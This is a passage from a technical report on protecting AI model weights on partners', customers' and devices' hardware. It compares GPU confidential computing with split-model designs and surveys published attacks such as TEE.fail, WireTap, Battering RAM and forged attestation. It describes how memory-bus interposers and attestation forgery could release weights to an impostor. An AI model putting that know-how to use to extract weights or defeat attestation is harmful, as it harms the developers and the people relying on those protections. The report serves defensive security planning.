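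They did not measure how much that route slows the model, and none of the other studies used more than one machine. A rough calculation suggests that the slowdown depends on how the model is divided. If the first server runs the first half of the layers and the second runs the rest, each generation step for 64 users sends about 2 MB between them, assuming a model 16,384 numbers wide at 16 bits a number. Crossing between GPU and processor once at each end would take about half a millisecond in total, plus network delay. A generation step for 64 users took about 22 milliseconds in one of the single-GPU tests, so the extra time would be modest. Dividing every layer between the two servers would require several exchanges per layer, and the delays would add up quickly.

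Rubin's rack avoids the problem for models of this size by placing 72 GPUs in one protected group. Even if each GPU had only as much memory as a B200, the rack would have about 13,000 GB.

### Protected GPUs compared with split models

Protected GPUs are much faster than split designs. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, a language model that stayed loaded lost at most about 48% of its speed, when vLLM launched every operation separately. In a split design, the 8-billion-parameter Llama that Saini and colleagues shielded with stored masks ran at about a thirteenth of its normal speed. The hardware and code quality differ too much for an exact comparison, but a GPU that works on plaintext doesn't have to wait for a processor in the middle of every layer.

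The protected mode also covers every weight. It doesn't leave most layers exposed, as SOLID does, or rely on a disguise that an attacker might undo. An attacker who can't defeat the hardware has only the model's answers to work from, which is the black-box baseline. This is true of both fine-tuned models and models trained from scratch, so the developer doesn't have to worry about whether an earlier checkpoint has leaked.

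A split design requires the developer to trust only the processor's TEE, whereas GPU confidential computing also requires trust in NVIDIA's chips, signing keys and closed firmware. Much of that added code is hard for outsiders to inspect. If either kind of hardware fails completely, the result is similar, because an attacker can usually restore a split model's weights with the keys inside its TEE.

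A protected GPU runs the original model without changes to its weights or architecture. TEESlice, by contrast, requires the developer to train new components, and systems with one-time masks convert the protected matrices to whole numbers. Many applications also run on protected GPUs without new code, as NVIDIA advertises, but the 39% loss shows that they may run slowly until someone adapts the serving software.

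### Hardware that few customers own

All the supported GPUs in these measurements are built for data centres. An eight-GPU Blackwell server costs several hundred thousand dollars, and in NVIDIA's test each B300 had a power limit of 1,100 watts, or 8.8 kilowatts for eight. A large company or cloud partner can meet those requirements, but a small clinic probably can't. This hardware is too large and draws too much power for cars, robots and phones, regardless of price.

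NVIDIA also lists a smaller Blackwell card, the RTX PRO 6000, among the GPUs with the protected mode, and Google has previewed confidential virtual machines that use it. The card has 96 GB of memory, so it could hold a model of perhaps 80 billion parameters at one byte each, with some space left for conversations. A trillion-parameter model would need at least 11 of these cards. When NVIDIA describes protected groups of up to eight GPUs, it mentions only the larger B200 and B300 servers.

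## How protection by the chip can fail

When a model runs entirely inside protected GPUs, an attacker has no weights to study. But the model's developer then depends on several companies, a large amount of software and a few people, and a failure in almost any of them could expose the whole model.

### What the owner of the weights has to trust

| Trusted part | Who controls it | What a failure could allow |
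|---|---|---|
| The processor's memory encryption and attestation keys | Intel or AMD | Reading the virtual machine's memory, or passing off an ordinary machine as a protected one |
| The GPU's firmware, identity keys and online checking services | NVIDIA | Loading the weights onto a GPU that doesn't protect them |
| The operating system and GPU driver inside the confidential virtual machine | The developer and NVIDIA | Copying the weights after decryption |
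| The serving program and its libraries | Whoever maintains and updates them | Copying the weights after decryption |
| The key broker and its list of approved software | The developer's own staff | Giving the key to software that copies the weights |
| The room where the server stands | The customer or cloud partner | Physical attacks that the chip makers exclude |

NVIDIA supplies the GPU, the keys that identify it and the reference values for judging it. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) point out in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* that a valid signature shows who made a piece of firmware, but not that the firmware is free of flaws.

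### Six paths between the processor and the GPU

Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, presented a fuller analysis at the MLSys conference in 2026. Of NVIDIA's software, only the driver modules for the operating system's kernel had public source code. The researchers added logging to these modules, swapped in a modified encryption library that recorded each call, and wrote small GPU programs to trigger particular operations. They also read the shared memory from the hypervisor's side, as a hostile host would. They could not inspect NVIDIA's firmware or most of CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming GPUs, so they offer "well-reasoned speculations" about those parts.

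They found six kinds of traffic between the virtual machine and the GPU.

| Traffic | What a hostile host could learn or change |
|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's management processor | Can't read the contents, but can read and alter the queue's headers, and so might reorder, repeat or drop commands |
| Memory transfers through that processor | Might infer the size of large transfers from their timing |
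| Reports of memory faults | Can see when a fault occurs, which carries little risk |
| Commands for managing shared memory | Can see and alter some queue pointers and signals, though signatures should still stop forged commands |
| Commands that erase memory | Can read the commands and alter the signals that report completion |
| CUDA programs and their data, including model weights | Unknown, because the software is closed |

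None of these findings exposed any weights. The one about erasure commands comes closest, because a false completion signal might lead the driver to treat memory as empty while it still held part of a model. The researchers did not demonstrate such an attack, and the GPU also wipes its memory when it resets, which limits the danger.

The last row matters most to a developer protecting weights. Gu and colleagues watched the CUDA driver collect encryption keys and call standard encryption functions, which fits NVIDIA's account of encrypted transfers, but they could not follow the data itself. Their conclusion that the system "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it" therefore rests partly on inference when applied to weights.

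The researchers reported all their findings to NVIDIA's security team, and the paper mentions no reply. Older drivers reused a general key for the erasure commands. Newer drivers have two separate keys for these commands, but one is not used yet.

The threat model includes an attacker who taps the PCIe connection. It excludes one who opens the GPU's package to probe the wires between the processor and its memory, because this is considered highly impractical. On Hopper servers in the eight-GPU mode, though, the unencrypted links between GPUs run outside the packages. A reply on NVIDIA's developer forum, in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, confirms that a physical attack could compromise that traffic, but adds that equipment for monitoring NVIDIA's proprietary links may be hard to obtain. Processors were also once commonly considered safe from physical attacks because the equipment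 was expensive or scarce.

### TEE.fail, WireTap and Battering RAM

A server keeps its main memory on removable modules outside the processor, connected to it by the memory bus. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2020), Lee, Jung and colleagues monitored this bus. The processor encrypted the data but not the memory addresses. The survey *Confidential Machine Learning Computation in Untrusted Environments* (2021) notes that the researchers could tell from the addresses which words a user had looked up in a protected dictionary program.

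In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for equipment like this, but they built theirs from second-hand parts for under $1,000. Their attack was the third of its kind in autumn 2025, and all three placed a small device between a memory module and its slot.

| Attack | Research groups | Protection attacked | Stated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven, Birmingham, Durham | Intel SGX (3rd-generation Xeon) and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | Under €50 |
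| WireTap | Georgia Tech, Purdue | Intel SGX (3rd-generation Xeon), with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech, Purdue, van Schaik LLC | Intel SGX and TDX (4th- and 5th-generation Xeon, Xeon 6) and AMD SEV-SNP (Zen 5), with DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 |

The price for Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the Xeon generations for all three attacks.

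According to Intel, both DDR4 attacks could reach the keys that sign SGX attestations. The WireTap team used such a key to forge attestations that a checker could not tell from real ones (Keysight, 2025). TEE.fail extended the forgery to TDX, the technology that many confidential virtual machines rely on. Chuang and colleagues extracted a certification key from a machine that Intel's attestation service rated fully up to date. With that key, they could vouch for software running on any computer, even one with no protection.

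The results for AMD are narrower. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a standard encryption library running inside a confidential virtual machine, even though the processors had a recent feature meant to prevent that kind of leak. They do not claim to have extracted AMD's attestation key.

All three attacks exploit the way server processors encrypt memory. The encryption is deterministic, which means the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result. An observer who sees a result repeat knows that the data has repeated, and can learn a lot from that without finding the encryption key. Intel's older SGX for personal computers varied the encryption with every write and resisted these attacks, but it protected at most a few hundred megabytes. Server chips have to protect up to a terabyte, and the stronger method would be much slower at that size.

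Intel has told the researchers that it can't change the encryption on existing processors with an update. *TEE Anchor* (2026) also calls waiting for robust hardware fixes unrealistic. A server that holds weights for several years would therefore have to resist every improvement on these attacks with its current memory encryption.

### How a forged processor report defeats GPU protection

Chuang and colleagues found that an NVIDIA GPU's attestation report isn't tied to a particular virtual machine, so a genuine report from one computer can pass as evidence about another. Without breaking the GPU, they combined a borrowed GPU report with a forged processor report, and a language-model interface running with no protection passed NVIDIA's check.

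That demonstration deceived users who believed their conversations were private, but a developer sending out weights would rely on the same kind of evidence. If the key broker accepted the forged report and the borrowed one, it would send the decryption key to an ordinary computer, whose owner could save the model to disk. The GPU's firewall and encrypted links would not prevent the theft, because the weights would never reach a protected GPU.

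No published attack has stolen commercial model weights by this route. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (Goodin, 2025) reports that the researchers attacked copies of real services, kept separate from the live ones. The attacker needs both control of the operating system and access to the memory slots. An administrator of a customer's server has both. A remote intruder at a cloud company controls only the operating system, and a technician may have access only to the slots.

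Other secrets besides attestation keys are also at risk. In a separate test, Chuang and colleagues took a private key directly from a program inside an SGX enclave, which gave them the master key of a blockchain network. A similar attack could work on a processor that handles the key to a model file, depending on how the software used the key. The weights are harder to reach this way once they have moved into the GPU, because a device in a memory slot cannot read the GPU's memory.

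### What the chip makers promise

Intel said TEE.fail did not change its position that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope, and it had earlier declined to register the two DDR4 attacks as vulnerabilities. It recommends an integrity-checking mode on newer Xeons, which can help against attacks like Battering RAM that manipulate addresses. Intel does not claim that this mode stops a device that only reads memory traffic. An Intel spokesman told Goodin that fuller protection would significantly raise the total cost of owning a server.

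In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD said it would not provide mitigations, for the same reason as with the earlier memory attack. But when other researchers used physical access to run their own code on AMD's security processor, the company released fixes even though it called the attack out of scope, according to its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

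NVIDIA told Goodin that physical controls, together with "trust controls such as those provided by Intel TDX", reduce the risk to GPUs. TEE.fail forged attestations for TDX, among other technologies, so most of the protection would have to come from the physical controls.

A customer who reads only general descriptions of the technology could easily miss these exclusions and reasonably expect a server in a hostile building to be safe. Goodin found that NVIDIA advertised protection against anyone with physical access to the servers, and that an Anthropic post described enclaves as including protections against physical attacks. The Confidential Computing Consortium lists monitoring the bus among the basic attacks that the technology should withstand, which is more than Intel or AMD guarantees.

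The remaining option is to check who has the machine. Intel suggests that platform owners identify the certificates of the machines they control, so that others can judge how well those machines are guarded. Chuang and colleagues go further and suggest accepting only a list of processors known to be in secure buildings. Such a list would stop an impostor from using a stolen key on an unlisted processor, provided that the key of every listed processor stayed secret. It would not stop the operator of a listed machine from attacking it. Similarly, Meta told Goodin that extra protections in its WhatsApp service would prevent impersonation, but it didn't dispute that TEE.fail could extract secrets from the AMD chips.

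### Software attacks in 2026

Other recent attacks need no physical access, which makes them more relevant to a cloud partner's remote engineers. One of these, Fabricked, appeared in a USENIX Security 2026 paper and is covered in Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*. It exploits a flaw in how AMD's processors direct memory traffic during start-up. The attack works every time, and it lets a malicious host read and write all of a confidential virtual machine's memory and forge attestation reports.

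AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* confirms a flaw in some Zen 5 products and lists fixes. AMD scored the flaw as a loss of integrity but not of confidentiality, even though the reported attack reads memory. A developer deciding how urgently to patch a server that holds model weights should go by the researchers' result rather than AMD's score. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* describes a separate flaw that could let a malicious hypervisor corrupt a protected machine's memory pointers. AMD has released fixes for that flaw too.

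Flaws like these fall inside the vendors' threat models, so the vendors fix them. Because an attestation report includes the firmware version, the key broker can refuse machines that haven't installed the fix.

That remedy fails if an attacker has the secret root seed behind the keys that sign the reports. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026) described a software-only attack that extracts this seed from AMD's EPYC Milan processors. AMD derives each chip's signing keys from the seed and the firmware version, so whoever holds the seed can sign a report for firmware that the machine isn't running. A patch could block the attack, but the developer would have to stop trusting any processor whose seed had already been copied, because that seed would no longer be secret.

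Other attacks observe a protected machine without reading its memory. AMD's *TDXRay* notice describes a research tool that traces which parts of memory an Intel TDX machine uses, down to a single cache line (64 bytes). AMD considers such techniques known and outside the SEV-SNP threat model.

These traces probably reveal little about the weights of a model that isn't split, because multiplying by a weight matrix normally touches the same addresses in the same order regardless of the numbers in it. They could reveal more about split designs. In TransLinkGuard, the TEE rearranges each row of data in a secret order, and anyone who learns that order can unshuffle the weights. If the program reads each number from its old position and writes it to its new one, the addresses depend on the secret order. A 64-byte block holds 16 numbers of 4 bytes, so a clean trace of the reads would narrow each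 number's original position from 14,336 possibilities to 16. Careful code can hide the order but runs somewhat slower.

### Whether splitting is safer when the hardware fails

Partitioning trusts fewer chips, but most published designs assume a perfect processor TEE, and a broken one defeats them as well. The secrets inside the TEE are small. The secret order for 14,336 numbers takes up about 22 kilobytes per layer, and an attacker who obtains it can unshuffle the weights without mathematical analysis or a public checkpoint. In SOLID, an attacker who took the few layers kept in the TEE would have the complete model.

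A forged attestation also works against both designs. One forged report could cause a key broker to release an entire model to an impostor, and nothing in the GPU would slow the theft. A developer who ships a split model still has to deliver the hidden part, and if attestation controls that delivery, the same forgery releases it. SLIP can avoid the problem by keeping its trusted part on the developer's own server, but each protected matrix then requires a network round trip.

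The two methods therefore share their largest risk. Let *c* be the chance that the processor's TEE fails. If it holds, let *g* be the chance that the GPU's protection fails, and *d* the chance that an attacker can rebuild the model from the part that a split design exposes. Then

chance of losing a model on protected GPUs = 1 − (1 − *c*)(1 − *g*)

chance of losing a split model = 1 − (1 − *c*)(1 − *d*)

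Which option is safer depends only on whether *g* is smaller than *d*. Suppose, for illustration, that *g* is 5% and *d* is 50%. If the processor's TEE has a 20% chance of failing, the developer loses the model 24% of the time with protected GPUs and 60% of the time with splitting. If the TEE has a 90% chance of failing, as it might against a determined owner with a memory-bus device, the figures are 90.5% and 95%, so the choice makes little difference.

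Nobody can measure these chances, but the published evidence on *d* is unfavourable for the lightweight disguises. Collapse recovered nearly all the value of fine-tuned models from exposed weights while the TEE worked perfectly. The evidence on *g* is more favourable, though thinner, because much of NVIDIA's system is closed and few outsiders have examined it. Splitting would do better in this comparison if a disguise with a sound security proof replaced the broken ones, or if someone found a serious flaw in the GPU's firmware.

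Splitting could also, in principle, allow stronger memory encryption, because a split model needs little protected memory. The older SGX for personal computers had the stronger encryption because it protected so little memory, and the TEESlice prototype ran on a desktop processor of that generation. Intel has discontinued SGX on consumer chips, so a developer can't plan a new product around it. But a future chip could offer a small, strongly encrypted region for a split model's secrets and leave most of the arithmetic outside.

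### Failures with sound hardware

Attestation identifies the software on a machine but doesn't show whether that software is secure. A confidential virtual machine for a large model contains an operating system, NVIDIA's drivers, a serving program and many libraries, and the serving program handles the unencrypted weights. If a specially written prompt could make the serving program run an attacker's code, the hardware would protect that code from the host just as it protects the model. The machine would still pass attestation, because it had started the approved program.

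A simpler mistake could expose the weights. Gu and colleagues explain that software normally has to encrypt data leaving the protected memory for a disk or network. If a serving program saved a copy of the weights as an ordinary file, perhaps during a routine backup, the host could read them. The customer also controls the network, and a developer who couldn't monitor it would not notice the weights being copied out. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model would take about 2.2 hours to copy over a connection of one gigabit a second.

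Updates make this harder to manage. The fixes that Asad and Grunseid used to restore speed all changed the serving software, and each change needs a new entry on the key broker's list. Someone has to check each version while under pressure to restore service or keep up with a competitor. Refusing updates is also unsafe, because old versions keep their known flaws.

The person who approves the list may be the weakest point. An employee who adds a version that copies the weights defeats every protection without forged keys or physical access, and the attestation would still be accurate. Requiring a second person's approval would help against one dishonest employee, but less against two careless ones who don't read the code. A split design also depends on approvals, but its trusted program can be much smaller because the serving program can stay outside the TEE. A flaw in the serving program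 then gives the attacker nothing that the machine's owner couldn't already see.

Governments can also pressure companies that users have good reason to trust. Large cloud companies guard their buildings closely, so an attacker is unlikely to get a hidden device into a memory slot. But Goodin notes that it is unclear whether a government with a valid subpoena could compel such a company to attack its own servers. A government might also try to compel a chip maker to sign altered firmware, which a processor or GPU would accept as genuine.

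## Choosing protection for weights held by partners, customers and devices

A developer deciding whether to put weights on somebody else's machine first needs to know how much harm a stolen copy could do. A competitor might need only a few weeks to reproduce a model fine-tuned to sort insurance claims, but a stolen frontier model could give a rival or a hostile state abilities it couldn't get any other way. The protections available to the developer then depend on the machine's hardware and on who can open its case.

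### RAND's five security levels

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, most of them at the research institute RAND, proposed a scale for this problem in which each level is defined by the attackers that a system should withstand. According to Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study, they identified 38 ways of attacking weights and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each one.

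| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed hacking groups |
| SL5 | The most capable states, when the theft is a top priority |

The top two levels are meant for models with dangerous capabilities. For these, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), the RAND study strongly recommends confidential computing where it is available, on three conditions:

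1. The TEE resists physical attacks.
2. The TEE generates the key that encrypts the weights and stores it inside.
3. Auditors have checked and signed the code in the TEE, and that code uses the weights only for running the model.

NVIDIA's protected GPUs depend on Intel and AMD processors, which don't meet the first condition because Intel and AMD don't claim to stop attacks on the memory bus. A guarded building can partly make up for this, but only if the developer isn't trying to protect the weights from the people who run it.

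The second condition is hard to meet when weights are sent to other machines, because a key that never leaves one TEE can't decrypt a file in another. One solution is a key server that runs in a TEE and releases keys only to other TEEs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this is difficult to build because some TEEs based on virtual machines have no permanent protected storage.

Split models have trouble with the third condition because they put disguised weights on a chip outside the TEE. Researchers have broken the fast disguises, so partitioning that relies on them probably helps only with SL1 and perhaps SL2. Whole-model GPU protection could contribute to SL3, and to SL4 if the building provides the physical security that the GPU lacks. These judgements are rough because the levels describe complete systems, and no component can meet one alone.

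SL5 is further away. In 2024, SecurityWeek reported the RAND study's conclusion that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers, and that the necessary measures might take five years. A first detailed standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared in 2026. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo calls for a national programme to reach that level and warns that AI models will strengthen attackers with fewer resources. If he is right, much less capable attackers will be able to do what now takes a research group.

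### A cloud partner's data centre

Of the four settings, cloud partners have the best hardware, including GPUs with a protected mode. The partner's technicians can touch the machines, but locked buildings and staff records make it risky for them to install a device in a memory slot. The weights held there are often the developer's most valuable, because the developer serves most of its customers through cloud partners.

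Protecting the whole model on the GPU suits this setting well. NVIDIA added an option for this, Confidential Bare Metal, on 21 October 2026, according to Jiemian News' *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* says the developer rents a whole server, then operates and verifies it without having to trust its owner. Few developers can have much experience with this option yet.

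Other cloud protections are still partly at the planning stage. CoreWeave lets customers keep the keys to their stored data and approve each visit by its support staff. Neither measure hides weights from someone who can read a running server's memory. CoreWeave has so far said only that it "intends" to add protection against that.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a design that doesn't need protected accelerators. A small program called a loader runs in its own virtual machine, decrypts the weights and passes them to the accelerator. The much larger serving software runs outside that virtual machine and can only send requests to the loader. The loader runs only programs signed by Anthropic's build system, and the signature shows that several engineers have reviewed the code.

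This would protect the weights from a flaw in the serving software or from one dishonest employee. It would give less protection against the cloud partner, since Anthropic says it will rely on its compute providers to secure the building and the hypervisor until accelerators can share encrypted memory with processors. In June 2025 Anthropic said the work was at an early stage and that it was too soon to predict its outcome.

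Anthropic also suggests limiting how fast data can leave servers that hold unencrypted weights. A server generating 11,000 tokens a second sends out roughly 45 KB of text a second, so a limit of one megabit (125 KB) a second leaves room for normal replies. Copying a one-terabyte model through that connection would take about 93 days, which gives the developer time to notice.

In 2024, OpenAI proposed accelerators that can prove their identity cryptographically and keep weights encrypted until they are loaded, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI*. This was one of six proposals, and it is weak evidence of what OpenAI's servers do now. The forum post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* gives about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch private AI clouds by mid-2027.

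Many services sold as confidential AI are built to protect users' data rather than model weights. Cohere's *Security Model*, for a service called Model Vault Encrypted, promises that neither the infrastructure provider nor the model provider can read a customer's prompts. The same hardware can protect weights, but a service built to protect users' data may not hide the weights from the cloud partner.

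### A customer's own servers

Hospitals, banks and government agencies often want a model on their own premises because they can't let their data leave. Some already have suitable hardware. The first general release of NVIDIA's design for protected containers supports the older H100 and H200 GPUs, according to the *Release Notes*. Others have cheaper cards with no protected mode.

NVIDIA has published a reference design for putting proprietary models, including frontier ones, on customers' servers. The developer controls the weights, the software image and the rules for releasing the key. The customer decides what data goes in, where the answers go and what the system records. Whoever operates the machine can turn it off or cut its network connection, but shouldn't be able to read the weights.

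NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists what the design does not stop, including physical attacks, side channels, flaws in the serving code and a compromised key administrator. Physical attacks matter most here because the customer controls the room where the server sits. Protected GPUs should stop the customer's ordinary administrators, and anyone who breaks into its network, from copying the weights. If the customer itself is willing to open the server, the developer mostly has to rely on the contract and the customer's concern for its reputation. A bank would probably lose more than it gained if it were caught tampering, but that risk might not deter an intelligence service.

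Google is the clearest example of a frontier developer taking this risk. In 2025, Hecht said in *NVIDIA Brings Agentic AI Reasoning to Enterprises With Google Cloud* that Gemini would soon run on customers' premises with NVIDIA's protection. NVIDIA announced in a later post that customers could deploy it, although the April 2026 report still called the service a preview. The service runs on Google Distributed Cloud, which Google manages and which can work at sites with no outside connection.

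Attestation is harder at a site with no outside connection. The machine can't contact a key server at the developer's office, so somebody has to bring the key or install a key server on the site. It also can't check with NVIDIA whether a GPU's certificate is still valid. A visiting engineer could bring updated lists of revoked certificates, but a GPU key stolen the day after a visit would keep working until the next visit.

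Developers and customers can also disagree about who may read the code in the protected machine. The code handles the customer's data as well as the weights, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic want every party to be able to audit its source. NVIDIA considers signed software and agreed rules enough for most cases, with source review for sensitive ones. Letting every party read all the code could reveal the developer's techniques. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) treats these techniques as a separate target, spread across code, documents and people's memories. To protect them, Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose a generic loader that contains no secrets, with the model's architecture delivered encrypted alongside its weights.

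Customers can instead run open-weight models, whose weights need no protection. *NVIDIA Local AI Systems Give America Private, Secure Access* (Delgado, 2026) describes clusters of up to eight small NVIDIA computers running large open-weight models such as Meta's Muse Spark Open. As open models improve, a developer can't charge as much for a proprietary model on a customer's premises, which makes the risk of theft harder to justify.

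### Vehicles and robots

Protected data-centre GPUs don't fit in a car or robot, so the model has to be small enough for an embedded chip. The owner, mechanics and eventually a scrapyard have physical access to the chip, for ten years or more in a car. A driving model would be valuable to a rival carmaker, though probably less so if the rival's cars have different cameras and controls.

Unlike an app developer, a carmaker can choose the chips and negotiate control of the trusted software when it buys them. It could therefore run a whole model of a few billion parameters inside the TEE, as TZ-LLM and FlexServe do, and generate text almost as fast as without protection. Neither system resists physical attacks, so a thief could still try to extract the weights from the computer of a wrecked car.

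Some suppliers avoid the problem by publishing the weights. In December 2026, NVIDIA announced new open-weight models, including some for autonomous vehicles and a robot model called GR00T 2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington*. A carmaker that starts from one of these models has only its own fine-tuning to protect.

Cars can use a server for requests that aren't urgent, such as planning a holiday route. Braking can't wait for a network, so the developer has to accept some risk to the weights that control it.

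### Phones

Phones have the least memory and the most owners. TrustZone can hold a language model of a few billion parameters if the phone maker cooperates, but the owner can attack it for as long as they like. The risk also grows with the number of phones. If each of a million phones independently has a one-in-a-million chance of leaking its weights, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. To keep the total risk near 1%, the chance for each phone would have to be about one in a hundred million. Real attacks aren't independent, because one person can publish a tool that works on every phone.

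Apple and Google keep their most capable models on servers. Apple said in 2024 that its on-device language model had about 3 billion parameters. Apple sends harder requests to its own servers, called Private Cloud Compute, and NVIDIA says its protected GPUs will help expand that system. Google puts a small model, Gemini Nano, on phones. In 2025 it released the weights of Gemma 3n and said the next Gemini Nano would share its architecture. Thieves would gain less from stealing the phone model if they could already download a similar one.

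App developers have fewer tools. Apple lets them ship encrypted models, which the phone decrypts when the app loads them. This protects the file, but an owner who has broken into the operating system can look for the decrypted model in memory. In a 2021 study, Sun and colleagues found that about 40% of Android apps with their own models didn't protect them at all. They also extracted models from about two thirds of the protected apps with fairly simple techniques.

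An app developer should only put a model on phones if the company could tolerate having it stolen. A phone maker can protect the whole model in the TEE, which is worth doing for a private fine-tune, but phones are a poor place for anything close to a frontier model because there are so many of them.

### Key expiry and tamper response

A developer can't get stolen weights back, but it can limit how long an honest machine is able to use them. Key expiry could work like a lease:

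1. The machine proves through attestation that it runs approved software, and receives a key that is valid until a set time.
2. Before that time, it has to prove itself again.
3. If it fails, the approved software erases the weights from memory and stops.

The software needs a clock that the owner can't turn back, and it has to stop when it can't reach the key server. Otherwise the owner could unplug the network cable and keep the model running.

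In September 2026, the confidential-computing company OPAQUE released an open standard called the Weight Custody Manifest. It keeps weights encrypted until the receiving machine meets conditions that the developer has signed, and lets the developer withdraw access later (Help Net Security, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, 2026). OPAQUE ran the key exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in the Azure and Google clouds. The standard is still a developer preview. Its 91 public tests use synthetic evidence and skip the GPU's cryptographic checks, so passing them doesn't show that a particular server is safe.

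Expiry works best against customers who follow the rules until the contract ends. It does nothing about a copy that somebody has already decrypted. Help Net Security points out that a valid signature looks the same whether it comes from an authorised machine or from a thief who has extracted the key. The thief could keep renewing the lease until someone noticed.

A cloud server can renew its lease every hour, but then a two-hour failure of the developer's key server stops every customer's model. A car might spend a month in an underground garage, so it needs a much longer lease, which gives a thief the same extra time.

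Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key server offline except when a machine needs to load a risky model. A large model can stay in memory for weeks, so the server might need to be reachable for only a few minutes a month. They also advise developers to remove old software versions from the approved list. Otherwise, an attacker could start a version with a known flaw, receive the key through the normal process and use the flaw to take the weights.

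Tamper response deals with physical access by erasing a device's secrets when a sensor detects that somebody has opened the case. Payment terminals and the modules in which banks store keys can do this. A server maker could add it too, which would make it harder to slip a device under a memory module. But an ordinary repair would also erase the keys, so the customer would need to contact the developer after replacing a part. A car's computer is easier to protect this way because the maker can seal it and replace the whole unit.

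The developer needs both sensors on the deployed machine and the list of approved machines that Chuang and colleagues proposed. Without the list, an attacker could request the weights with an attestation key extracted from some other processor. With both measures, the attacker has to defeat the sensors on one of the listed machines. State laboratories might manage this, so the combination suits SL3 better than SL5.

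### Comparing the options

The table compares the choices for each setting. "Developer's facilities" means the weights stay on machines the developer controls and customers send their requests over a network.

| Setting | Whole model in protected hardware | Partitioning | Smaller or less valuable model | Developer's facilities only | Key expiry and tamper response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud partner | Best choice for most models, because the hardware exists and the partner guards the building | Little reason to use it, since it is slower and exposes disguised weights | Useful if the partner lacks protected GPUs | Best for models that need SL4 or SL5 | Short leases are practical |
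| Customer's servers | Good if the developer trusts the customer not to open the machine | Useful for older GPUs and modest fine-tunes | Good where trust is low | Best if theft would be dangerous, but some customers can't send their data out | Good with a list of machines; hard at sites with no connection |
| Vehicle or robot | Possible for models of a few billion parameters if the maker controls the trusted software | Slows casual copying | Best choice | Too slow for steering or braking | A sealed unit can erase its keys, but leases must be long |
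| Phone | Possible for phone makers, within limited memory | Slows casual copying | Best choice | Best for harder requests | Expiry suits connected apps; erasing keys after a repair would annoy owners |

The "developer's facilities" category is less secure than it sounds, because many developers rent their data centres and depend on another company's guards and technicians. But the developer can watch the queries, limit outgoing traffic and patch a flaw everywhere on the same day.

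### When partitioning makes sense

The best candidate for partitioning is a modest fine-tune on hardware the customer already owns. Suppose a small company has trained an open 8-billion-parameter model to write medical letters, and a clinic wants to run it on a graphics card with no protected mode. The clinic can't reasonably spend several hundred thousand dollars on a server, and its data can't leave the building.

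If the developer only encrypted the file, a capable administrator could still copy the weights from the GPU's memory while the model ran. With partitioning, the copied model wouldn't work without repair, which requires the right public checkpoint and some knowledge of the research. Most clinics have no reason to try to repair it. The fine-tune will also lose value when a better open model appears, so the protection may only need to last a year or two.

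TEESlice has the best evidence that it protects fine-tunes, but its masks take a long time to prepare. Masks prepared overnight might be enough for a clinic that writes a few letters a day, but not for a busy call centre. SOLID is much faster but suits fine-tunes poorly, because the public checkpoint they were trained from contains a version of the layers SOLID hides. The fast disguises would deter only somebody who doesn't know about the published attacks.

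The strongest objection is that the developer can't take the weights back when a disguise fails. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that thieves may steal encrypted weights and keep them until someone finds a way to decrypt them. Disguised weights are more exposed to this, because their protection is much weaker than ordinary encryption and has a record of failing quickly. Wang, Dong and colleagues presented ArrowCloak in 2025, and Liu and colleagues broke it in August 2026. A car sold with ArrowCloak would have stayed on the road for many years after the protection failed, and replacing the scheme in new cars would not protect weights that somebody had already copied.

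For a frontier model, the savings are also too small to justify the risk. If training cost $300 million, a $300,000 protected server costs a thousandth as much as the model. Customers who want such a model on their premises can reasonably pay for the server, and those who can't afford it can send requests to the developer instead.
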